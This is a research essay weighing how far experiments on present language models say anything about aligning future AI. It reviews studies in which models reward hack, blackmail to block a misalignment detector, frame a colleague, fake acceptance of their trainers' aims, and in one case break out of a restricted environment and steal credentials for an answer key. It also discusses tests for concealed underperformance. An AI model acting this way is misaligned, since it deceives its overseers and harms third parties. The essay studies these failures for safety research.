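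Greenblatt, too, called "nearly no data" overstated. He agreed that the good behavior of ordinary chatbots is little evidence about far more powerful systems, but thought that careful experiments with model organisms could provide a good deal. Ruthenis conceded that a taste for provocative headlines may have influenced the title, and restated the main claim as being about forward passes. On this version, what present networks compute in a forward pass may lack something essential to an AGI's thinking, so an AGI may not share their limits. Ruthenis also accepted that present models provide some data on how training works, including the effects of reinforcement and the biases of gradient descent. This is a substantial concession because the theory of mesa-optimization is largely about what training produces. Researchers could therefore test parts of it on present models even if Ruthenis is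 right about forward passes.

To estimate how much evidence language models provide, one commenter imagined that people feared an invasion by superintelligent aliens, and that scientists captured an animal from the aliens' planet. If the animal was as smart as a chimpanzee and would happily summarize novels and follow instructions, the commenter thought this would be significant good news. Ruthenis answered with the example of a tribe that adopts a puppy from a nearby technological civilization. The puppy grows up loyal, but the tribe learns nothing from this about whether the civilization plans to wipe them out. The commenter replied that language models are easy to steer even though they can do difficult intellectual work, which puppies can't.

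The commenter treated language models as evidence of strength 1.5:1 or 2:1 for the claim that AI could greatly speed up science without having dangerous goals. This means we'd be 1.5 to 2 times as likely to see models like these if the claim were true as if it were false. Somebody who gave the claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1:4, should then raise it to between 27% and 33%. That change is modest, but larger than "nearly no data" suggests. The commenter also asked Ruthenis when to start counting such evidence, if not yet. Systems will probably become more like AGI gradually, so it makes little sense to give no weight to any system before the final one.

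### A design like the brain

In two June 2025 posts titled *Foom & Doom*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, predicted a new kind of AI that learns roughly as the human brain does and might replace language models. Humans invented language, science and technology with nobody to copy. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a fairly simple learning method can produce such abilities, and that AI researchers have yet to find it.

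Language models acquire most of their abilities by imitating human writing. Byrnes thinks this helps explain why they behave comparatively well, since they pick up human habits along with human knowledge. A brain-like system would instead choose actions because it predicted that they would lead to reward. Byrnes expects such a system to pursue its goals ruthlessly unless its designers find a reward function that prevents this, and nobody yet knows how to write one. Byrnes also expects little warning, because once researchers had the right method, they might need only a little more work to get from an unimpressive system to a superintelligence. That would leave few intermediate models to test.

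If Byrnes is right, the human brain is the best source system for some questions, because its learning methods and social instincts would be closer to the target's mechanism than anything in a chatbot. Byrnes also argues that good behavior wouldn't carry over to future systems because it comes from imitating text. Researchers can partly check this now, since developers have been adding more and more reinforcement learning to models that began by imitating text. If imitation keeps these models well behaved, their behavior should get worse as more of their ability comes from reward, unless developers compensate.

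Even a clear result of that kind would not show whether a brain-like design will arrive. Byrnes doubts that anyone can turn the later stages of language-model training into real continual learning, in which a system keeps gaining knowledge and skills as it works. A language model that learned this way would count against Byrnes's forecast.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

A theory about systems that nobody has built can be very hard to refute. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) makes this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The paper is by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work could destroy the world. The book argues that AIs trained by methods like today's will end up with preferences alien to ours and, once they are powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of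 pursuing them.

Barnett and colleagues asked for a theory that also makes predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. They argued that if a theory of deep learning only makes predictions about superintelligence, nobody can test it in practice. They said it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares cited present failures in an online appendix to their book, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail and antisemitism are human behaviors, so these cases fit human-like motives better than alien ones. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a model's friendliness weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues objected that this is like suspecting that a coworker who brings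 in homemade cookies plans to poison the office.

The comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody has adjusted the coworker's brain to produce cookies. But it does illustrate that if bad behavior makes a theory more probable, good behavior must make it less probable, at least slightly. Suppose the theory has a probability of 0.4, and the chance of seeing a certain failure in present models is 0.5 if the theory is true and 0.2 if it is false. Seeing the failure raises the theory's probability to 0.63, and not seeing it lowers the probability to 0.29. A defender can argue that not seeing the failure should lower the probability only a little, but then either the failure must be rare even if the theory is true, or the two chances must be close together. In the second case, seeing the failure would be only weak support for the theory.

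Defenders of the book replied when the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One wrote that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the behavior may not appear, or may be trivial to counter, until systems are very capable. The commenter argued that if a person can think of a way to deceive trainers that present models can't carry out, that is already a reason to worry about models that will be able to. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce the behavior, critics dismiss the experiment as contrived.

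This is a good explanation of why a theory might predict nothing alarming in weak models. A child who can't yet talk can't lie, and we learn nothing about the child's honesty from that. But the defense works only if we specify which abilities a model needs before the theory predicts deception. Otherwise a defender can always say that the latest well-behaved model wasn't capable enough.

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay thought catastrophe becomes possible when three conditions hold: developers direct an AI toward a goal too complex to specify reliably, it has to act in situations that nobody can simulate well and where some mistakes are catastrophic, and it is capable enough to make such mistakes. The commenter wrote that no existing system met all three, so the theories that predict later catastrophe also predict roughly the good behavior of present models. This makes these theories testable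 in principle, but the decisive test would be extremely dangerous.

Barnett and colleagues think safer tests will be available because AIs will go through a long stage in which they can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't conquer anyone. Developers could find and fix problems during that stage. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that methods that work on an AI too weak to resist must still work on the first try on one that could win. Studying intermediate systems could test part of the theory by showing whether misbehavior increases with ability, but it can't show how a system behaves when resistance would certainly succeed.

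A successful prediction is also weak evidence for a view if everyone else made the same prediction. Another commenter on the forum pointed to a 1998 simulated bicycle whose designers rewarded it for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles. Researchers had seen systems exploit badly chosen rewards long before language models existed, so new examples don't particularly favor the view that AI will kill everyone.

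The charge of unfalsifiability is stronger against Yudkowsky and Soares's book than against Ruthenis. The book makes a claim about training methods like today's, so if it is true, we can reasonably expect some evidence of it in today's models. Ruthenis expected the danger to come from a different kind of system, and made forecasts about language models that could turn out to be false.

### The forecast in 2026

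Language models and the systems that descend from them have since done more original work than Ruthenis expected. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a scaffold in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best versions. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. That July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. By late 2026, systems descended from language models had proved major open theorems, though proving a theorem isn't the same as inventing a field.

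Some of these systems have also misbehaved covertly. Yudkowsky and Soares's list of failures, which Barnett and colleagues quote, includes regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scheming by Claude Opus 4, which left messages for itself. The cheating may be only a habit that training happened to reward, but leaving messages for itself looks more like the plotting that Ruthenis thought language models couldn't do.

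On one reading, the forecast failed. Ruthenis had expected the companies to move on from language models to another approach, but the new systems came from continued work on language models, and nobody had to find a grand theory of cognition first. And if Claude Opus 4 is a language model, then language models can scheme, which the forecast seemed to rule out.

On the other reading, the companies made the kind of change that Ruthenis warned about. Developers trained the chatbots of 2023 to predict text and then adjusted them using human ratings. They also put later models through long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks and placed them in scaffolds with tools and memory. Ruthenis had promised safety only for the 2023 training setup, and the accident in the essay begins with a developer who still thinks of the system as a language model with some scaffolding and a small tweak. Great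 ability and covert misbehavior then appeared at around the same time, as we'd expect if earlier models had lacked both for the same reason.

This second reading predates the results. Ruthenis wrote in the comments on *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that if more complex setups did reach AGI, they "would not meaningfully count as 'just an LLM'". But without limits, this rule would make the forecast impossible to refute, because any language model that did something impressive would stop counting as one. The second reading also weakens the claim in the essay's title because, as a commenter replied, if AGI consists of language models plus scaffolding, then work on aligning language models is relevant to it. On either reading, Ruthenis seems to have wrongly expected a new architecture to arrive before agents that reason in text became powerful.

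To decide between the readings, people would first have to agree on which changes to training or design make a system no longer a language model, without considering what the system can do. Researchers could then make several versions of one pretrained network. One would receive only the kind of training that chatbots had in 2023, and the others would receive increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. The researchers would test each version with and without a scaffold. If the second reading is right, the 2023-style version should remain unoriginal and free of scheming however large it is, and the other versions should show more covert misbehavior as they become more capable. A 2023-style version that made major discoveries would refute the forecast. If the versions with more reinforcement learning became much better at research but no more deceptive, that would cast serious doubt on the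 claim that safety and weakness have the same source.

The comparison would have to control for ability, since a weak model may behave well only because it isn't capable of misbehaving. Researchers could compare a large network that had little reinforcement learning with a smaller one that had a lot and performs equally well on the same research tasks.

Researchers would also have to find out whether a model that misbehaved covertly was plotting in Ruthenis's sense. Suppose a model did worse work on one research project than on others of equal difficulty, and didn't say so. It might have learned an aversion to certain topics that makes its work worse whatever the consequences, or it might be trying to stop research that it judges to be wrong. Researchers could tell the model that another team will finish the project if it fails. A plan to stop the research would then have no purpose, but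 an aversion should still make the work worse. They could also tell the model that it can refuse openly without penalty. If it then refused, that would suggest the concealment was a response to its circumstances and not an aim in itself.

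## How abstractly can a mechanism be described and still be tested?

If future systems have a different design, a description of a mechanism in terms of a language model's parts won't apply to them, but a more abstract description might. For example, the same equation describes Turner's spring and circuit, though they share no parts. But a description can also be too abstract. "The system pursued something its designers didn't want" covers failures that have nothing else in common, so we learn very little about one system from knowing that it is true of another.

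### One failure at four levels

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a model asked to write a program might make it exit before any tests run, so that none fail. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, that learning to reward hack can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They told a model about several such cheats, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and in tests unrelated to those tasks it also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to accept its trainers' aims. Researchers call this spread of misbehavior beyond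 the training tasks *emergent misalignment*.

When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated during training but didn't become more broadly misaligned. Researchers call this way of changing the prompt *inoculation prompting*.

Anthropic's model and training tasks are private, but other researchers have repeated the experiment with open models. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a correct program would fail. They then averaged ten measures of misbehavior into a score, where higher is worse. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking securities rules. In another, it can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. The training runs that ended in cheating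 averaged between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as runs that never learned to cheat.

Researchers can explain the spread at four levels, from the parts of the network to the reasons that any agent with a goal would have:

| Level | Claim | What a future system must have | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Learning to cheat strengthens a particular feature inside the network, and that feature causes the wider misbehavior | A counterpart of the feature | Suppressing the feature leaves the misbehavior unchanged |
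| Algorithm | The model has learned that cheats also do other bad things, so once it cheats it behaves like that sort of character | A learned link between cheating and other wrongdoing | Breaking the link makes no difference to the spread |
| Training pressure | Rewarding cheats makes a model worse in general, because a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one | Training that rewards cheats, and a starting point from which the broad change is easier | Systems with this training and starting point cheat but otherwise behave as before |
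| Incentive | An agent that wants a high score has a reason to cheat and to disable whatever would stop it | A goal of scoring well, and enough ability to see what threatens it | An agent with that goal knowingly passes up a cheap and safe way to raise its score |

The claims also make different predictions. An agent with the incentive in the last row has no reason to misbehave when its score isn't at stake, whereas a model that has taken on a bad character might misbehave in any situation.

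### When are two circuits the same?

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides evidence at the level of circuits. In it, OpenAI researchers identified a pattern in a network's internal numbers that they called a "toxic persona" feature. They then compared a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking with a version that didn't cheat. Neither gave misaligned answers on the main measure, but the feature was more active in the version that had learned to cheat. If the feature is a cause of misalignment, an inspector might notice the change inside a network before it shows in behavior.

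To look for this feature in another model, researchers need to know what would count as the same feature there. Trott lists five ways in which components of two networks can correspond:

- They do the same job.
- They appear at a similar point in training.
- They are in a similar position, such as the middle layers.
- They are connected in the same way to other components.
- They occupy the same region of the space of possible weights or activations.

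Trott thinks two circuits must do the same job to count as a match, but doesn't consider agreement on the other points strictly necessary. Such agreement gives more confidence that the match is real.

In the Pythia models Trott studied, the attention heads that attend to the previous token were more consistent in when they appeared in training than in which layer they appeared. This kind of attention grew along nearly the same curve in models that differed only in their random starting weights, with an average correlation of 0.99. Between models of different sizes, the average correlation was 0.95. But in the smallest models, the heads ended up in the third layer in some runs and the fourth in others.

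This suggests that a claim about timing will apply to more kinds of systems than a claim about location, at least for simple components. A timing claim could even apply to a network with no attention heads, as long as researchers can identify something that does the same job. Jose and Stastny observed a regularity in the timing of behavior. Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat during training, and in the runs that started with invented documents, it leveled off once the model was cheating nearly every time. Researchers could look for the same sequence in a system with completely different parts.

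Whether two networks share a circuit can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the networks have the same design. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained two networks to predict the next step of short logical proofs, one normally and the other with 75% of its weights held at zero. From each network they extracted a circuit, a small set of components that was enough to preserve its predictions. When they compared groups of connections, the two circuits overlapped little, sometimes barely more than chance would produce. When they compared the ten highest-ranked attention heads, the overlap was high. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule.

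Researchers can easily test a claim about a specific circuit in the model where they found that circuit, but the claim is hard to extend to the next model and may not make sense for a new architecture.

### What is the model computing?

Researchers working at the level of algorithms ask what the network computes, regardless of which parts compute it. One possible answer is the character explanation in the table. Another is *reward-seeking*, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

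Inoculation prompting is evidence for the character explanation. The prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable, but the model still earns the same rewards for the same cheats. If those rewards were enough to cause the spread, the prompt shouldn't prevent it. Its effect makes sense if the spread comes from what cheating implies about the cheater's character.

Jose and Stastny tested this further by trying to change how the model interpreted cheating before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. After this training, the model endorsed that view and defended it in debates. When they then rewarded it for cheating, it became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents, with its four runs scoring between 0.37 and 0.55.

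The method could work. In a separate experiment, the documents linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a link the original model didn't have. After the model given these documents learned to cheat, it gave more answers based on consequences. Jose and Stastny infer that documents can add a new association but have trouble overriding an old one. If so, the character explanation has to refer to an association that researchers can't measure by asking the model what it thinks of cheating.

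Reward-seeking can be tested more directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what the grader prefers cause its behavior. To measure this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

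The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had been trained with reinforcement learning to be more capable but had no safety training. A version from late in that training broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's behavior therefore came to depend much more on what it thought would earn reward. On coding tasks, its tendency to side with the grader also grew over training, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

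This definition applies to any system, transformer or not, that has beliefs about how it will be graded, provided that researchers can change those beliefs. If a future system doesn't learn from documents as language models do, researchers could look for another way to change its beliefs and make the same prediction.

A small gap between the two copies would count against reward-seeking only if the documents had changed what the model acts on. Jose and Stastny's results show that we can't assume this, because their model professed a view, sincerely or not, that didn't have the expected effect on later training. This doubt applies less to a gap as large as 87% versus 9%, because the documents clearly affected behavior.

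The definition is also too broad for some purposes. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval to avoid modification so that it can pursue some other goal later. Both models would pass the test for reward-seeking, but only the second would be deceptively aligned. Researchers worried about deceptive alignment would therefore need a further test, such as telling the model that nobody will ever modify it again.

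### Does the same training produce the same mechanism?

Researchers could avoid looking inside future systems if similar training reliably produced similar mechanisms. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows what dangerous future models will look like. But they argue that if a model organism and a future model are produced by roughly the same training, we can expect their internal representations to roughly match too.

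Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, give a reason why training might favor a broad change. To make a model misbehave only in a narrow area, they had to add a penalty that discouraged wider changes. General misalignment fitted the training data better and was less sensitive to small disturbances. A claim based on this finding would apply to any system for which the broad solution is also easier, which depends on what the system learned beforehand. For example, a network that has only ever played one video game lacks the general concept of wrongdoing that a language model learns from text about villains.

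*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes specific results as varying between settings while "the broader behavioral pressure remains the same". Experiments support this better for cheating than for the misbehavior that is supposed to follow from it. When Golechha et al. described the cheats in the prompt, all four of their open models learned to use them under most training settings, but the effects on other behavior were inconsistent. In a version of the experiment that used invented documents instead, two training runs of a small Olmo model, differing only in random seed, framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of trials. For a larger Olmo model, the rates were 25% and 15%. When the researchers combined documents and prompts, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat but became *less* misaligned by their overall measure.

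A later Anthropic experiment is a bigger problem for the idea that similar training produces similar mechanisms. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a large Claude model that underwent extensive reinforcement learning in 80 production environments known to be vulnerable to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Its chain of thought showed a strong desire for a high score. But when there was no clear grader, or no way to gain reward by misbehaving, it appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to protect itself or sabotage research.

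In 2025, rewarding cheating had produced a model that misbehaved broadly, whereas here it seems to have produced a reward-seeker. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell what caused the different results. Still, knowing that training rewarded cheating is not enough to identify the mechanism. This matters for safety testing because tests without an obvious grader could expose the broadly misaligned model but miss the reward-seeker.

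### Misalignment in any system with goals

In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2023) makes a more general claim. Dung argues that misalignment doesn't depend on a specific architecture or way of training. The argument uses three systems:

- An agent that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points for hitting targets along the route, and the agent found that it could score more by circling and crashing in one spot than by racing.
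- GPT-3, which learned only to predict text, and produced falsehoods and offensive statements.
- ChatGPT, which had further training on human ratings but still did both.

Dung first has to show that these systems were misaligned and not merely incompetent. A weak chess program loses games, but its moves are still aimed at winning. In the three cases, the desired behavior seems no harder than what the systems did. Finishing a boat race is easier than discovering the loop that scores best, and a less capable agent might have missed the loop and raced as intended. Small changes to a prompt can improve a language model's answers, which suggests that the model already had the necessary ability.

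These cases show that misalignment can arise from more than one kind of training, and in systems with and without language. They are weaker evidence about architecture, because all three systems are deep neural networks and ChatGPT is a descendant of GPT-3. Dung gives no example from outside deep learning and leaves it to future research to determine how far the claims extend beyond it. The argument for extending them is that any system with goals can have goals that differ from what its designers intended.

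Dung counts a system as having a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. By that standard even a simple chess program has goals, so the claim covers nearly every system that anyone might build. But the claim is only that a mismatch is possible. The three mismatches also had different causes. The boat agent exploited a badly chosen score, while GPT-3 repeated the kinds of errors and insults that people write. Correcting the game's scoring or removing falsehoods from the training text could therefore help with at most one of these two systems. The cases are evidence that future systems may be misaligned in some way, but they don't give us a mechanism to match.

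Dung also claims that some misalignment is the default result of machine learning, and this claim is easier to test. Researchers could take a sample of new training projects, including projects that use unfamiliar methods, and record how often the first attempt produces the intended behavior. If it usually did, the claim would be false. We can't estimate this rate from three failures that people noticed because they were failures.

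The incentive claim in the table is narrower than Dung's because it applies only to systems with a goal of scoring well. Researchers therefore have to show that a system has that goal without relying on the cheating they want to explain. Højmark and colleagues' test is one way to do this. Without such a test, the claim could survive any result, because a defender could say that a system that didn't cheat wanted something other than a high score. Theorems about capable agents might establish that some goals or internal models are unavoidable, but researchers would still have to check that a system meets the theorems' assumptions.

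### Is reward hacking like jade?

An agent that steers a boat in circles to collect points and a language model that disables its tests are both reward hacking. Does studying one help us understand the other? Philosophers have debated this kind of question under the name *multiple realization*, where different mechanisms produce the same function or behavior. A standard example was pain, which humans and octopuses might both feel although their nervous systems are very different.

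In 1992 Jaegwon Kim argued that a category is a poor basis for generalizing if its members are physically very different. He compared such categories to jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. Suppose that every piece of jade anyone has examined is green, and we then discover that all the pieces were jadeite. We have good evidence that jadeite is green, but none about nephrite. In the same way, Kim thought, if pain has very different physical bases in different creatures, observations of pain in one kind of creature don't support conclusions about pain in another.

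Jerry Fodor had defended the opposite view since 1974. One of his examples was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Money can be metal, paper or an entry in a ledger, and no interesting physical description covers all of it, but economists can still generalize about it. Replying to Kim in 1997, Fodor said that jade is a misleading comparison because it is just jadeite or nephrite, whereas pain is a kind in its own right, with regularities that hold whatever it is made of. He admitted that he didn't know why the world contains such regularities.

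Ned Block, who also replied to Kim in 1997, suggested two reasons. One is that the laws of nature limit the ways of doing any particular job. A teacup can think and talk in a Disney film, but a real teacup doesn't have enough structure to do either. The other is that evolution, learning and human designers all select things that do a job well, so the survivors resemble each other in whatever respects the selection favored, but may have nothing else in common. Bird wings and airplane wings both produce lift, for example, but we can't infer from bird wings that airplane wings have feathers.

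A study of small networks illustrates both of Block's reasons. For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. A network could check whether a string had as many closing brackets as opening ones, or whether the brackets were properly nested. The string ")(" separates the rules, because it has one bracket of each kind but isn't properly nested. On new strings like this, most networks fell into distinct groups that followed one rule or the other.

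Networks that followed the nesting rule didn't all work the same way inside. Among those with attention heads that tracked nesting, most had one type of head, some had another, and some had both. When the researchers tested the effects of these heads, some worked against the nesting rule. Yet the presence of such heads on ordinary strings predicted which rule a network would apply to the new ones, so researchers could generalize about nesting networks despite the differences between their circuits. The group didn't include single-layer networks, which never learned to check nesting. However, all 270 networks were small transformers with closely related training, so Kim could object that the finding may not hold for other kinds of network, just as a finding about jade may not hold for nephrite if Li and colleagues had examined only jadeite.

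For reward hacking, Block's point about selection seems to me the most useful part of this dispute, and it gives each side something.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well. So if a new system's training rewards cheats and the system happens to try them, we can expect it to keep cheating, whatever its internals. We have much less reason to expect it to frame a colleague, because the coding tasks never rewarded that. Framing a colleague is a side effect of the training, and side effects depend on the system's internals, as Kim would predict.

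This matches the results so far. All four of Golechha and colleagues' models learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats. When the information came only from invented documents, the two Olmo models still learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models didn't. Among the models that did cheat, the wider misbehavior varied between models and even between seeds. Whether a remedy works also depends on a model's internals. An inoculation prompt works by changing how a model interprets cheating, so it can't help a boat agent that doesn't understand language. Similarly, physicists who treat Hawking radiation as universal can ignore microscopic differences only for effects that don't depend on them.

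### Descriptions that fit every network

An algorithm-level description is testable only if some networks don't fit it. Researchers often use a method called *causal abstraction* to check whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and has to say whether the answer to "Are these two equal?" is the same for both pairs. One possible algorithm is to compute the answer for each pair separately and then compare the two answers.

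To test for this algorithm, researchers need a map that translates the network's internal numbers into the algorithm's steps. They run the network on two different inputs, take the numbers that supposedly represent the judgment about the first pair, copy them from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They repeat this many times and count how often the prediction is right.

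Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as researchers like, this test is worthless. A perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for a task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer of the network preserves all the information about the input.
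3. At every layer, some setting of the internal numbers leads to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps can fit into the order of the network's layers.
5. The network gives the right answers for the task.

This works because, under the assumptions about the layers, the internal numbers still contain the whole input. A complicated enough map can therefore recover the input, run the algorithm, and set the internal numbers to values that lead to the required output, even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

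The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that anybody could find it from a limited number of examples. But Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on a language task in which, for instance, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. With a complicated map, they got a perfect score for Pythia models that still had their random starting weights and couldn't do the task. With linear maps, which can rotate the internal numbers but not otherwise transform them, a 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect score only after full training.

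A simple map, such as a linear one, makes the test informative again, but it assumes that networks store information in a simple way. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly. But some small recurrent networks that learn to repeat sequences do store variables this way. If a future architecture does too, a linear map could miss an algorithm that is there, and an unrestricted map wouldn't help because it would find any algorithm researchers looked for.

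Researchers would be sensible to choose the type of map in advance and also try it on an untrained copy of the same network. If the untrained copy passes, the result is not evidence of what training produced. This control would also work for an unfamiliar architecture.

The same problem arises with goals. We can describe any behavior as the pursuit of some goal if we make the goal complicated enough, as in Barnett's example of a person who lets a coin toss decide between medicine and law. A goal explains behavior only if it is simpler than a list of what the system did and predicts what the system will do next.

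### What a usable claim has to contain

An abstract claim about a mechanism can be tested only if it rules out some possible observations. For example, the claim that a model seeks reward would be false if the model's behavior stayed the same when its beliefs about the grader changed. The claim that "some mismatch between goals and intentions is possible" is much harder to test because almost any behavior is consistent with it.

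The claim should also name an intervention, because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior until an intervention affects them differently. Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about the grader, and MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the meaning of cheating. For a future architecture, researchers must be able to carry out the intervention without knowing the names of the system's parts.

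Finally, the claim needs scope conditions that researchers can check before they see the result. Otherwise they can excuse any failed test by changing the scope afterwards, as Ruthenis's rule about which systems count as just language models would allow.

The 2025 finding could be restated to meet these requirements. If a system has learned from human writing to associate cheating with other wrongdoing, and it is rewarded for cheats it has reason to think are forbidden, it will misbehave more on unrelated tasks than a copy that receives the same rewards after being told the cheats are allowed. This claim can be stated without mentioning layers or attention heads, and equal rates of misbehavior in the two copies would refute it.

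Existing evidence already casts some doubt on this claim. Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect of inoculation in Llama, but they note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Perhaps those models associated cheating with wrongdoing too weakly for much to spread from one to the other, even without inoculation. To defend the claim this way, researchers would have to measure the association before training and use it to predict which models inoculation will help. The claim also makes no prediction about a brain-like system that has never imitated human writing.

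## Do formal results show what any capable agent must contain?

A mathematical proof about all capable agents would apply even to a brain-like AI whose architecture was unknown, as long as the AI met the proof's assumptions.

Computer scientists have a result of this kind about sorting. Suppose a program learns about the items in a list only by comparing them two at a time. Three items can stand in six orders, but two yes-or-no comparisons have at most four possible outcomes, so the program will sometimes need a third. By the same reasoning, it will sometimes need at least 22 comparisons for ten items. This holds for every such program on any computer, including programs nobody has written yet, but not for a program that sorts another way, such as by dropping numbered cards into numbered slots.

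In *Selection Theorems* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed looking for similar results about agents. A *selection theorem* is a result about what kind of agent a process such as evolution, machine learning or market competition will favor across a broad class of environments. One reviewer of the post made the comparison with sorting and expected such theorems to survive changes in how people build AI.

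Wentworth's examples include the coherence theorems, which concern agents that make bets. A strategy is dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. An agent whose strategy isn't dominated chooses as if it assigned probabilities and values to the outcomes and maximized the expected value. But this describes only the agent's behavior, and the agent may not store any probabilities or values. Wentworth listed it as an open question whether agent-like behavior implies an agent-like internal structure. The reviewer also objected that the coherence theorems assume fixed and complete preferences, which people don't have, and that the AI systems that matter might not be agents.

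### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that goes further. In the theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is, in each state of the environment, to lead to each possible next state. Researchers use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

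The theorem applies to simple environments with finitely many states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent receives goals such as reaching a certain state at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose length is its *depth*, *n*, and can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

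The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate *δ* if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible chance is 80% and *δ* is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

To see how the proof works, suppose we want to know how likely a door is to open when the agent pushes it. We let the agent choose between two goals for ten pushes, opening the door at most *r* times or opening it more than *r* times. Its actions reveal which goal it has picked. If the true probability is 0.7 and *r* is 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance of success, so a perfect agent picks that. If *r* is 7, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. We infer from the switch at seven that the door opens about seven times in ten. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late,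 so we can infer only a range for the probability.

Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices determine an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

When *P* is 0.5, the limits are:

| Goal depth *n* | Failure rate *δ* | Largest possible error |
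|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have learned a good deal about its environment if its goals are long enough.

Even a perfect agent can be ignorant of rare events. If an action causes an accident once in a thousand times, the limit on the error in the estimated probability is 0.006 for a perfect agent with goals of depth 51. That is six times the probability, so the agent may never have learned that the accident can happen. The result also fails for agents that only pursue goals for the next step. Such an agent needs to know that pushing a door works better than pulling it, but not whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50. Richens and colleagues proved that no method could extract a useful estimate of these probabilities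 from its choices.

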